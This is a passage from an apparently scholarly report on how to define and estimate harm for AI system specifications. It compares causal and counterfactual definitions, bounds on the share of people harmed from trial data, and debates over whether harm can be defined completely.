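| *CH*: the car hits the stationary car | *CH* = *C* and not *FH* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
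| *O*: Bob's outcome | 0.5 if *FH* = 1; 0 if only *CH* = 1; 1 if neither | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the manufacturer's model, the system has two options: doing nothing (*F* = 0) and steering into the fence (*F* = 1). By the but-for test, steering into the fence improved Bob's outcome from 0 to 0.5. But AC2 allows the modeller to hold *CH* at its actual value of 0, because the car did not hit the stationary car. With *CH* held at 0, doing nothing would have left Bob uninjured, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1.

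If the default is that Bob is uninjured, H1 and H2 hold, so the system harmed him. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to a worse outcome. The harm is therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob but was justified.

Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. His model gives *F* a third value, 2, for alerting the driver, and in this model Bob misses both the fence and the stationary car if he is alerted. Setting *F* = 2 gives an outcome of 1 without holding anything else fixed. H3 now holds as well, so the system strictly harmed him.

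Bob and the manufacturer can agree on the definition and on everything that happened, but they disagree about whether alerting the driver should count as an option and whether he would have reacted in time. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this, and say the model is valuable because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. Someone could also dispute the default, arguing that nobody in Bob's position could expect to escape without a minor injury. If *d* were therefore set at 0.5, H1 would fail and there would be no harm on either model.

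### Harm as a loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues compare what an agent did with a default *action*, written *ā*. Their models include hidden variables for whatever nobody observes, such as a patient's genes, and attach probabilities to them. If an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y* under *ā* = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

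where the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have had. To calculate it, the modeller first uses the actual outcome to infer which hidden facts are likely. The modeller then keeps those facts, replaces the action with the default, and works out what would have happened. Wherever the person would have been better off, the difference in utility counts as harm. Wherever they would have been worse off, the harm is zero. The result is the average over all the possibilities.

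Benefit is the same calculation with the two utilities exchanged. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, they replace utility with the **harm-penalised utility**

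*V* = *U* − *λh*

where *λ* is the agent's aversion to harm. An agent with *λ* = 2 accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least three extra units of benefit.

With a penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, but a specification may need a fixed limit. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies such a limit to a similar measure of harm, for systems that offer their user, a human expert, a set of possible answers. A system harms the user only when they would have been right without it, and the aim is to keep the expected harm below a limit the user chooses.

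Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

Their model assumes three independent hidden factors. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Combining the factors gives six groups.

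| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | Dies | Dies | Dies |

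If the default is no treatment, and survival has utility 1 and death utility 0, a treatment's expected harm is the share of patients who die under it but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has no such patients, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 10 per cent of patients who are robust but allergic, so its expected harm is 0.1.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

The two treatments have the same outcome statistics. A designer could make an algorithm prefer Treatment 1 by counting deaths under Treatment 2 as worse, but Richens and colleagues argue that no such fix is reliable. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred. Expected utility, rewards learned from human feedback and the usual penalties for risk are all factual.

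Suppose the two treatments exchange mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 now kills allergic patients and Treatment 2 only fails to help some patients. Each treatment keeps its recovery rate and its score under any factual objective. The designer's algorithm still chooses Treatment 1, which now kills people who would have recovered on their own.

Their general theorem concerns *strictly harmful* actions, those for which another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (This differs from strict harm in condition H3.) They prove that, for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. The proof constructs several changed environments with the same outcome statistics, so a factual objective gives each action the same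 expected value in all of them. The environments differ in how a person's outcome under one action relates to the same person's outcome under the default.

The theorem assumes that the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. For the default action and two others, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of the others. A patient who would rather be treated and die than go untreated and live would violate this condition. The theorem also assumes that the designers keep the objective fixed when conditions change. It shows that a damaging change in conditions exists, but not that one is likely.

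The proof also restricts the agent to a choice between two options, which matters more than the theorem's statement suggests. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, yet it never leads to a strictly harmful action, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The practical lesson therefore applies to systems that sometimes have to depart from the default.

When *λ* is above zero, maximising the harm-penalised utility never selects a strictly harmful action. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an action with less harm and no less utility always scores higher. But calculating this utility requires a causal model that is correct and remains so when conditions change, and outcome data alone are not enough to determine one.

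Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice invests 80 dollars, with an expected return of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and return the 80 dollars. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, however large the penalty, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade if *λ* is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so the protection depends heavily on the value someone chooses for *λ*.

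Richens and colleagues also apply their measure to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published statistical model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose. The default is a dose of zero. Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and average improvement by only 2 per cent.

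This happens because the average improvement barely changes near its peak, while the variation between patients keeps growing with the dose, so more patients end up worse off than they would have been without the drug. But the expected harm is small. Under the paper's formula and parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Utility in this example is just the symptom score, so the side effects that a doctor would also weigh do not count as harm.

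### The same treatments under the other definition

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the other group's definition to measure the amount of harm. It takes the lower of two utilities, the default and the best that an alternative would have caused, and subtracts the actual utility. Suppose a tip of 20 dollars is usual but a diner has only 5 dollars in cash. She does not harm the waiter by leaving all of it, but if she leaves 1 dollar, the harm is 4 dollars.

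In the analysis of the two treatments, being cured is the default, and each treatment is compared with both alternatives. A treatment's harm is then the share of patients whose deaths it causes.

Under Treatment 1, 20 per cent of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of these, or 16 per cent of all patients, so choosing Treatment 1 caused their deaths. The other 4 per cent would have died whatever the doctor did, and Beckers and colleagues find nothing to hold fixed that would have saved them. The harm is therefore 16 per cent.

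Treatment 2 also leaves 20 per cent of patients dead, but the treatment itself kills them. If a patient would otherwise have died of the disease, the treatment preempted the disease, just as the chatbot preempted the website. Holding fixed the fact that the disease did not kill the patient shows that the treatment caused the death, so the harm is 20 per cent.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
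| But-for test, compared only with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| But-for test, compared with both alternatives | 16% | 16% |
| Actual causation, compared with both alternatives (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

The middle row, which neither research group reports, follows from the six groups of patients. In that row, adding the other treatment as an alternative removes the difference between the two. Treatment 1 does better in the last row only because of the 4 per cent of patients whom nothing could have saved. Treatment 2 counts as the cause of death when it kills these patients, but Treatment 1 does not when it fails to save them.

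Even this depends on the equations, which Beckers and colleagues do not write out. Their result requires that Treatment 2 would not have cured an allergic patient even without the allergic reaction. Suppose instead that Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone and then kills the allergic patients. Every patient lives or dies as before, but a modeller can now hold fixed that there was no allergic reaction and find that switching from Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 would have saved the last 4 per cent. The harm of Treatment 1 then rises to 20 per cent, the same as that of Treatment 2.

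Beckers and colleagues object most strongly to using no treatment as the default. With that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment would be preferable to Treatment 2, which saves 30 more patients out of every 100. This objection is decisive against a rule that only minimises harm, but its force against the harm-penalised utility depends on *λ*. No treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so the agent withholds Treatment 2 only if *λ* is above 3. Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 for the antipsychotic, so a value above 3 is not extreme.

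Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harm against a placebo or no treatment. If Treatment 1 works less well than Treatment 2 for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, not harmful. They accept that the stricter comparison may suit a doctor who knows which treatment each patient needs. But in the example nobody can tell in advance who is resistant or allergic, so a rule against all harm in the stricter sense would forbid both treatments.

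*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) shows that comparing several treatments in pairs by counterfactual harm can also produce a cycle, in which each treatment looks less harmful than the next and the last looks less harmful than the first. Measuring every treatment against a single fixed default avoids the cycle, because each treatment then has one harm score.

### Counterexamples to both definitions

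Beckers and colleagues point out that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action never does harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the prescribed drug. If following the guidelines is the default, prescribing the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a basis for comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. Someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment, which gives a harm above zero.

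They in turn argue that Beckers and colleagues find harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, so a modeller may hold that fixed, and on that assumption a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. H3 does not exclude this case, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue, and so would have been no worse off.

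H1 can also miss a harm. Bob has one dollar. Alice steals it, and a sympathetic colleague gives him another. If the default is one dollar, Bob ends up at the default, so under H1 Alice did not harm him. To count the theft as harm, the author would have to set the default higher than anything Bob had reason to expect.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a more general version of their definition, in which the modeller measures harm only along chosen causal routes. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, the modeller ignores Alice's effect on Eve and finds that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result and offers no principle for choosing the routes.

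Richens and colleagues defend that freedom with two cases. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and many would say she did not in the second, but both cases have the same variables, equations and utilities. Richens and colleagues measure the direct effect of the theft and the total effect of the shooting. If both judgements are right, no formula based only on the causal model and the utilities can reproduce them. Somebody has to decide which kind of harm is relevant, and the reason for that decision is not in the model.

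### The cost of computing harm

Beckers and colleagues' definition is also hard to compute. They first noted that deciding whether an event caused harm is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which is DP-complete. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding harm is also DP-complete.

In the theory of computation, a problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes, and in co-NP if it can quickly check a counterexample that shows the answer is no. A DP problem combines one question of each kind and asks whether both answers are yes. A DP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in DP.

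For harm, the NP question is whether some alternative action, with some set of variables held fixed, leads to a better outcome, and the co-NP question is whether the proposed cause has no unnecessary parts. Any subset of the other variables might be the one to hold fixed, and each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. The time needed to check for harm is therefore likely to grow exponentially with the size of the model.

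Beckers and colleagues do not expect the amount of computation to matter much in practice, because many models of harm will have few variables with few values. Richens and colleagues disagree. Even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, which nobody can search exhaustively. The but-for test takes much less computation, since it needs only one calculation for each alternative action. A specification author who wants a verifier to handle a large model therefore has a practical reason to use the but-for test, although it gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption.

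### Harm to many people

Most specifications concern more than one person. The obvious way to measure harm to a population is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the results. Beckers and colleagues attribute this method to their rivals and argue that it can give answers people would reject.

Adding up harm across people ignores who suffers it. Suppose two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If one policy harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority, the totals are equal, but few people would be indifferent between them. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty whenever the average harm to a protected group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set margin. Whoever writes the formula then has to list the groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

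Small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose that driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident. Expected harm can then favour the slower speed, but most people prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can match this preference by replacing each probability with a weight and giving the tiny risk of death a weight of zero.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same device to a puzzle from Norcross. One premature death seems a greater harm than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem a greater harm than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people readily take such a risk by driving to a pharmacy for painkillers. Yet the same exposure seems a greater harm than one death when the risk comes from poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues explain the apparent cycle by saying that people give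 too little weight to the familiar risk of driving and too much to the frightening risk of gas.

This may well describe how people judge, but it is a weak reason for putting the same weights into a specification. Beckers and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's finding that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, and that more people died as a result. A system that used these weights would have recommended driving. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policy-makers will have to weigh how people judge against how they should judge.

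The choice of default also affects the total when harms are added across people. In a familiar objection to maximising utility, a hospital could save five dying patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Beckers and colleagues say that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by and leaving him alone harms nobody. But leaving him alone harms nobody only if the patients' default is to die. If their default is to stay alive but ill, doing nothing leaves them worse off than their default when taking the organs would have saved them, so the hospital harms all five under the definition.

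### What the author has to supply

Both groups acknowledge that their definitions leave important choices to the user, and neither gives a general method for making them. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage. For example, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. The causal model and utilities are the same in both places; only the default differs. They likewise treat disagreement about euthanasia as disagreement about the appropriate default for a patient in great pain.

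This makes the disagreement easier to locate, but it also lets an author reach almost any verdict on a disputed case by choosing a suitable default. A default is useful in a specification only if the author fixes it before seeing the cases it will apply to.

The modeller must choose whose preferences the utility function represents. In an example where a parent refuses a child ice cream, Beckers and colleagues allow the modeller to use the parent's view of what is good for the child. A chatbot's developer could likewise use their own view of what is good for users, and nothing in the formula would show that it had replaced the users' view.

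The choice of variables can matter as much as the default. Suppose someone pulls a drowning woman from a river and breaks her arm. If the model's only options are this rescue and letting her drown, the rescue does not harm her. But it does if the model also includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact and the default is that she is saved uninjured. Whoever writes the definition also has to say whose model of the world counts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines causal harm relative to an AI system's own internal model, so a system could expect to do no harm because its model leaves out the option that would have avoided the harm.

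Suppose, in the bromide case, that a website would have led the man to take bromide if the chatbot had stayed silent. The harm is zero if the definition makes silence the default action and counts every causal route. But if it makes normal health the default utility and uses actual causation, the chatbot harmed the man. A verifier could check a system against either specification, but the proof would not show which one the people who asked for "no harm" had in mind.

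## Estimating harm when the alternative outcome is never seen

We know that the second of the two treatments in *Counterfactual Harm* harms 10 per cent of patients only because the example stipulates which patients would have recovered on their own. For a real drug, a hospital would have to estimate that share, because it can observe each patient's outcome with the drug or without it, but not both. Statisticians call these two outcomes the patient's *potential outcomes*. A chatbot's developer has the same difficulty finding out how many users are worse off than they would have been if the chatbot had not replied.

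### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomised trial deals with the missing outcomes by comparing groups. Researchers assign patients to treatment or no treatment at random, so the groups are alike on average and a difference in recovery shows the treatment's average effect. Suppose a trial is large and well run enough to give both recovery rates exactly. Let p₀ be the share of patients who recover without treatment and p₁ the share who recover with it.

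If every patient either recovers or dies, there are four kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | *a* |
| Benefits | Dies | Recovers | *b* |
| Is harmed | Recovers | Dies | *h* |
| Never recovers | Dies | Dies | *d* |

The patients who recover without treatment are those who always recover and those whom the treatment would harm, so *a* + *h* = p₀. Similarly, *a* + *b* = p₁. The four shares add up to 1. These are three equations with four unknowns, so one number remains free. In terms of *h*, the other shares are

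*a* = p₀ − *h*  
*b* = p₁ − p₀ + *h*  
*d* = 1 − p₁ − *h*

No share can be negative, so

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The upper limit holds because a treatment cannot harm more people than would recover without it, or more than die with it. A population with any value of *h* between the limits could produce the same trial results.

In the two-treatments example, half of untreated patients recover and 80 per cent of treated patients do. The share harmed can therefore be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Here are three of the populations that fit:

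| | Harms nobody | Harms 10% | Harms 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recover | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Benefit | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Are harmed | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Never recover | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The first column matches Treatment 1 and the second matches Treatment 2. A larger trial would not distinguish them, because the uncertainty about *h* does not come from the sample size. The figure of 10 per cent for Treatment 2 depends on the assumption that the fatal allergy is as common among patients who would have recovered without treatment as among the rest. The treatment would harm nobody if only patients who would have died without it had the allergy, and 20 per cent of patients if only those who would have recovered had it.

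Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only when the outcome of one of the two options is certain for almost everyone, given their measured characteristics. He gives the example of online platforms testing a new version of a product on a random half of users. If half of users click under each version, the change may affect nobody, or it may cause half of all users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

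Defining harm in terms of actual causation does not avoid the problem. The figures Beckers and colleagues calculate for the two treatments depend on the share of each kind of patient and also on how a treatment kills, so they require even more information that a trial does not provide.

### Using what is known about each person

Researchers can narrow the interval by applying the formula separately to people with different characteristics. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the example into two equal groups. In the first group, 95 per cent recover without treatment and 75 per cent with it, so the treatment harms between 20 and 25 per cent of them. In the second, 5 per cent recover without treatment and 85 per cent with it, so it harms at most 5 per cent. The overall recovery rates are still 50 and 80 per cent, but the share harmed is now known to be between 10 and 15 per cent.

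Kallus shows that averaging the limits over the groups in this way gives the narrowest interval the data allow. This requires that everyone had some chance of receiving either option and that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the option a person received is unrelated to how they would respond. A randomised trial meets both conditions by design. One person's treatment must also not affect another person's outcome.

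The interval narrows more when the characteristics predict outcomes better. In Kallus's simulation with seven characteristics, it runs from 0 to 50 per cent when they predict nothing, and shrinks to a single value of 25 per cent as they become highly predictive. He also applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling, in which switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without personal characteristics, the data were consistent with the switch harming nobody. Including them raised the lower limit above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have lost out. However, the characteristics were only weakly informative, and the method cannot identify who those people were.

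The lower limit rises above zero only if the new option does worse on average in some group. Anyone who knows which group that is can stop using the option there. In the blood-test example, a doctor would treat only the second group, and the treatment would then harm between 0 and 2.5 per cent of all patients. Kallus proves that the lower limit is always zero once everyone receives the option that is better on average for their group, so group averages can't show that anyone is still harmed.

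### What people's own choices reveal

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, narrow the interval by combining a trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves. In their simplest example, 10 per cent of trial patients die with the drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10 per cent and kill another 10 per cent. Suppose that everybody in the survey survives, whether they took the drug or avoided it. The patients who died in the trial must then have been assigned the option they would not have chosen, so the drug kills 10 per cent and saves another 10 per cent. If instead everyone in the survey who took the drug had died and everyone who avoided it had survived, the drug could not have saved anybody.

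In the main example, women and men have the same trial results, and 70 per cent of each choose the drug, but their survey results differ.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: recover with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: recover without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: take it and recover | 19% | 49% |
| Survey: take it and die | 51% | 21% |
| Survey: avoid it and recover | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: avoid it and die | 9% | 9% |
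| **Result: benefit from the drug** | **28%** | **49%** |
| **Result: are harmed by the drug** | **0%** | **21%** |

In the survey, 21 per cent of all men avoid the drug and recover. The trial shows that only 21 per cent of men recover without the drug, so these men account for all such recoveries. Similarly, 49 per cent of men take the drug and recover, and they account for every recovery with it. The men who avoid the drug would therefore never recover if they took it, so the drug would harm the 21 per cent of men who recover without it.

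Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that give an exact answer. To state the general result, let *r* be the share of people in the survey who recover, and *m* the share who either take the drug and die or avoid it and recover. Then

max(0, p₀ − p₁, *r* − p₁, p₀ − *r*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁, *m*, 1 − *m* + p₀ − p₁)

This usually still leaves a range of possible values. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) keep the same trial results but change the survey so that *r* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.6. The share harmed then lies between 0 and 12 per cent, compared with 0 to 21 per cent from the trial alone.

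The method depends on differences between the people who choose the drug and those who avoid it. It also requires the trial and the survey to draw on the same population, and each person to respond to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or were assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that taking part in a study can create fears and expectations that affect the response, and that trials recruit by strict health criteria.

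Dawid and Senn consider these assumptions implausible. They cite TARGET, a large arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed substantially at the start, and so did the outcomes of those on lumiracoxib. A trial and a market survey are likely to differ much more. An interval that rests on a false assumption may not contain the true share.

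### Should doctors use these numbers?

Mueller and Pearl hold that the proportions of people a treatment harms and helps should influence treatment decisions. In their main example, they say a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man has "a serious cause for concern". They also suppose that the drug with no average effect on survival relieves pain for a while. If it had no other effect, everyone would want it. If it also killed 10 per cent of people and saved 10 per cent, they think people with mild pain would refuse it.

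Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule, under which a doctor treats a patient if people with the same known characteristics are more likely to recover with treatment than without it. Among rules that use the same information, this one produces the most recoveries. In the pain-relief case, a patient who cannot tell which kind of person she is faces a 10 per cent risk of death whether or not she takes the drug, so the standard rule gives her no reason to refuse it.

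Mueller and Pearl do not state an explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues express their position as "treat if *b* > (1 + *λ*)*h*", where *λ* is the aversion to harm from the harm-penalised utility and the default is no treatment. Setting *λ* to 0 gives the standard rule. With *λ* = 2, a doctor would not treat the men in the example, because 49 per cent is less than three times 21 per cent. Only 21 per cent of them would then recover, compared with 49 per cent if treated.

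Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how this could be ethical. Giving harm extra weight unavoidably means fewer recoveries, so anyone who thinks it worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one has already accepted some loss of this kind. But the loss here is large, because out of every 100 men, the cautious rule avoids 21 deaths that the drug would cause and allows 49 that it would prevent.

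In this example, asking each man what he would choose works better than either rule. The drug harms only men who would avoid it, and if each man follows his own preference, 70 per cent recover. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove a general version of this result. They show that survey data raise the lower limit on harm exactly when the treatment's average effect has opposite signs among those who would choose it and those who would not. In that case, a doctor who knows what the patient would choose can use the standard rule without estimating counterfactual harm.

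Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they raise two difficulties for the counterfactual one. Patients almost never learn which of the four kinds they belong to, so nobody can check afterwards how well a policy did by the counterfactual standard. And when the data give only an interval, the decision-maker needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case or minimising the greatest possible regret, and different rules can lead to different treatments.

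Watson and Beckers (2026) reply in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that a doctor may not need to know the exact share. Because *b* − *h* = p₁ − p₀, the cautious rule is equivalent to "treat if *h* < (p₁ − p₀)/*λ*", so an upper limit on *h* can be enough to justify treatment. They apply this to the case in which Dawid and Senn could only narrow *h* to between 0 and 12 per cent. With *λ* = 2, the threshold is 14 per cent, so the cautious rule recommends treatment for every value in that range. The standard rule also recommends treatment.

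Watson and Beckers also combine the same trial results with another invented survey to show how much each assumption contributes. The last column gives the largest aversion to harm at which the data still justify treatment.

| Data and assumptions | Share harmed | Largest *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0–21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 0–16% | 1.75 |
| Both, if treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0–11.5% | 2.44 |
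| Both, if treatment harms nobody | 0% | No limit |

The third row allows some harm because Watson and Beckers use models in which chance affects the outcome even when every cause is fixed. These models also answer Dawid and Senn's objection that potential outcomes make sense only in a deterministic world, but they change what the harm estimate means. If a patient has an even chance of recovery with or without a useless pill, the models imply a 25 per cent probability that she would recover without it and die with it. This probability counts towards harm, although few people would call it harm at all. Watson and Beckers recognise this effect and suggest that a smaller *λ* may be appropriate.

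The reply answers the practical objection when the upper limit is low enough, but it is not meant to address the ethical one. Beckers and colleagues think that their objections to using no treatment as the default also apply to Mueller and Pearl, and that Dawid and Senn's approach has the known limitations of maximising expected utility.

### Writing a specification that data can support

A specification that limits the share of people harmed is safest if the verifier checks the highest share consistent with the data against that limit. The world model would then be the set of all causal models that fit the data, and the system would pass only if harm stayed within the limit in every one. In a randomised trial, where researchers know each person's chance of treatment, Kallus's method gives a valid upper bound on the share harmed in large samples even if the statistical models of recovery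 are wrong, although the bound may be higher than necessary.

This protection causes false alarms. If the specification allows harm to at most 5 per cent of patients, the treatment that raises recovery from 50 to 80 per cent fails, even if it harms nobody. When the only evidence is trial data without personal characteristics, a treatment can pass only if at most 5 per cent of patients recover without it or at least 95 per cent recover with it. The counterfactual specification is then equivalent to a requirement on ordinary recovery rates, which doesn't need to mention harm.

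An author who finds this too strict can add an assumption that narrows the interval, and should state it as part of the guarantee, as in "the treatment harms at most 11.5 per cent of patients, provided that it lowers nobody's chance of recovery". Watson and Beckers show that the data refute this assumption if the recovery rate in the survey does not lie between the two rates in the trial. A rate between them does not show that the assumption is true.

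Such assumptions are easy to overlook when the world model is a single causal model. A verifier would calculate that Treatment 2 harms exactly 10 per cent of patients, and the result would not show that this figure depends on who has the allergy. An auditor can test for this by changing the model's equations without changing the predicted trial results, then checking whether the calculated harm changes.

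The remaining option is to define harm without a counterfactual. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) identifies which measures of loss researchers can estimate from data like those of a randomised trial. The measure must be additive, which means it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome. If Y₀ is a patient's outcome without treatment and Y₁ is the outcome with it, each scored 1 for recovery and 0 for death, then counterfactual harm is Y₀ × (1 − Y₁), which is not additive because the product depends on both outcomes. The difference Y₀ − Y₁ is additive, and its average is the difference in recovery rates, p₀ − p₁, but it lets one person's benefit cancel another's harm.

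Sarvet and Stensrud discuss the same condition for a choice between two treatments. If the choice doesn't change the value of the outcome for people who would recover with both treatments or with neither, a trial is enough to estimate the measure only when saving a patient counts exactly as much as killing one. Someone who weights them equally therefore loses nothing by avoiding counterfactuals, but someone who wants "first, do no harm" to mean that harm counts for more has to use the upper limit or add an assumption.

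Sarvet and Stensrud also define *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient receives a treatment even though people with the same relevant known characteristics do better on average without it. Researchers can test for this harm in an experiment if one group receives the default. If the default is a referral to a doctor, for example, a trial that compares a chatbot's advice with a refusal does not show whether the advice is worse than the default.

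By this definition, neither treatment is harmful compared with no treatment, so it misses the difference that *Counterfactual Harm* was meant to capture. Whether a treatment counts as harmful also depends on what the decision-maker knows. In the blood-test example, treating everyone is harmless if nobody has taken the test, but treating the first group is harmful once the results are known. A chatbot developer could similarly find less harm by recording less about users' health or debts. A specification that uses this definition must therefore list the characteristics the developer has to measure.

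## Whether any definition of harm can be complete

Some writers argue that nobody could ever finish defining harm, however much care they took or data they collected. A *complete* definition would give the right verdict in every possible case, where the right verdict is the one that matches people's considered judgement. The arguments against complete definitions come from moral philosophy, information theory and the theory of computation, and they often run together three questions:

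- **Existence.** Does any description that avoids value words fit all the harmful cases and no others?
- **Computability.** If such a description exists, can a computer work out whether it fits each case?
- **Agreement.** Do people judge cases alike, so that there is a single notion to define?

Other words show that the answers to these questions can differ. Everybody agrees on what it means for a computer program to halt, and the definition is exact, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A computer can easily apply a definition of "adult" based on age, but countries disagree about the age. Friends may agree for years about which jokes are funny without being able to say what the funny ones have in common.

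### Shapelessness

The philosophical argument starts from *supervenience*, the widely accepted thesis that two cases cannot differ in value unless they also differ descriptively. If one piece of advice is harmful and another is not, they must also differ in some other way, such as the dose or the reader's health. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that supervenience is compatible with there being no descriptive way "of grouping just such items together", however long a list of harmful cases someone describes. In that case, only a person who already understood the word "harmful" would see why those cases belong together and be able to identify new ones. Philosophers call this idea **shapelessness**.

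The definitions that philosophers of harm defend could be correct even if McDowell is right about shapelessness, because they explain harm using other evaluative terms. The counterfactual comparative account, for example, asks whether someone would have been "better off". The causal formulas of Richens, Beckers and their colleagues work in the same way, because they take a utility function as given. The difficulty would come in replacing the utility function with a description of symptoms, income, years of life and so on. Anyone writing a specification has to do this, because a world model contains variables such as the level of bromide in the blood, and a verifier cannot calculate well-being from them without a rule.

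There is little evidence for shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claims only to remove a "prejudice" against the idea by showing that supervenience does not exclude it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly advocate is that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, and he replies that it may equally well not be. He also argues that shapelessness, if real, is not specific to value. The cases that fall under "pain" or "belief" may likewise have nothing in common in non-psychological terms. Shapelessness would then be an ordinary feature of many words, and no reason to think harm especially hard to define.

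### Particularism

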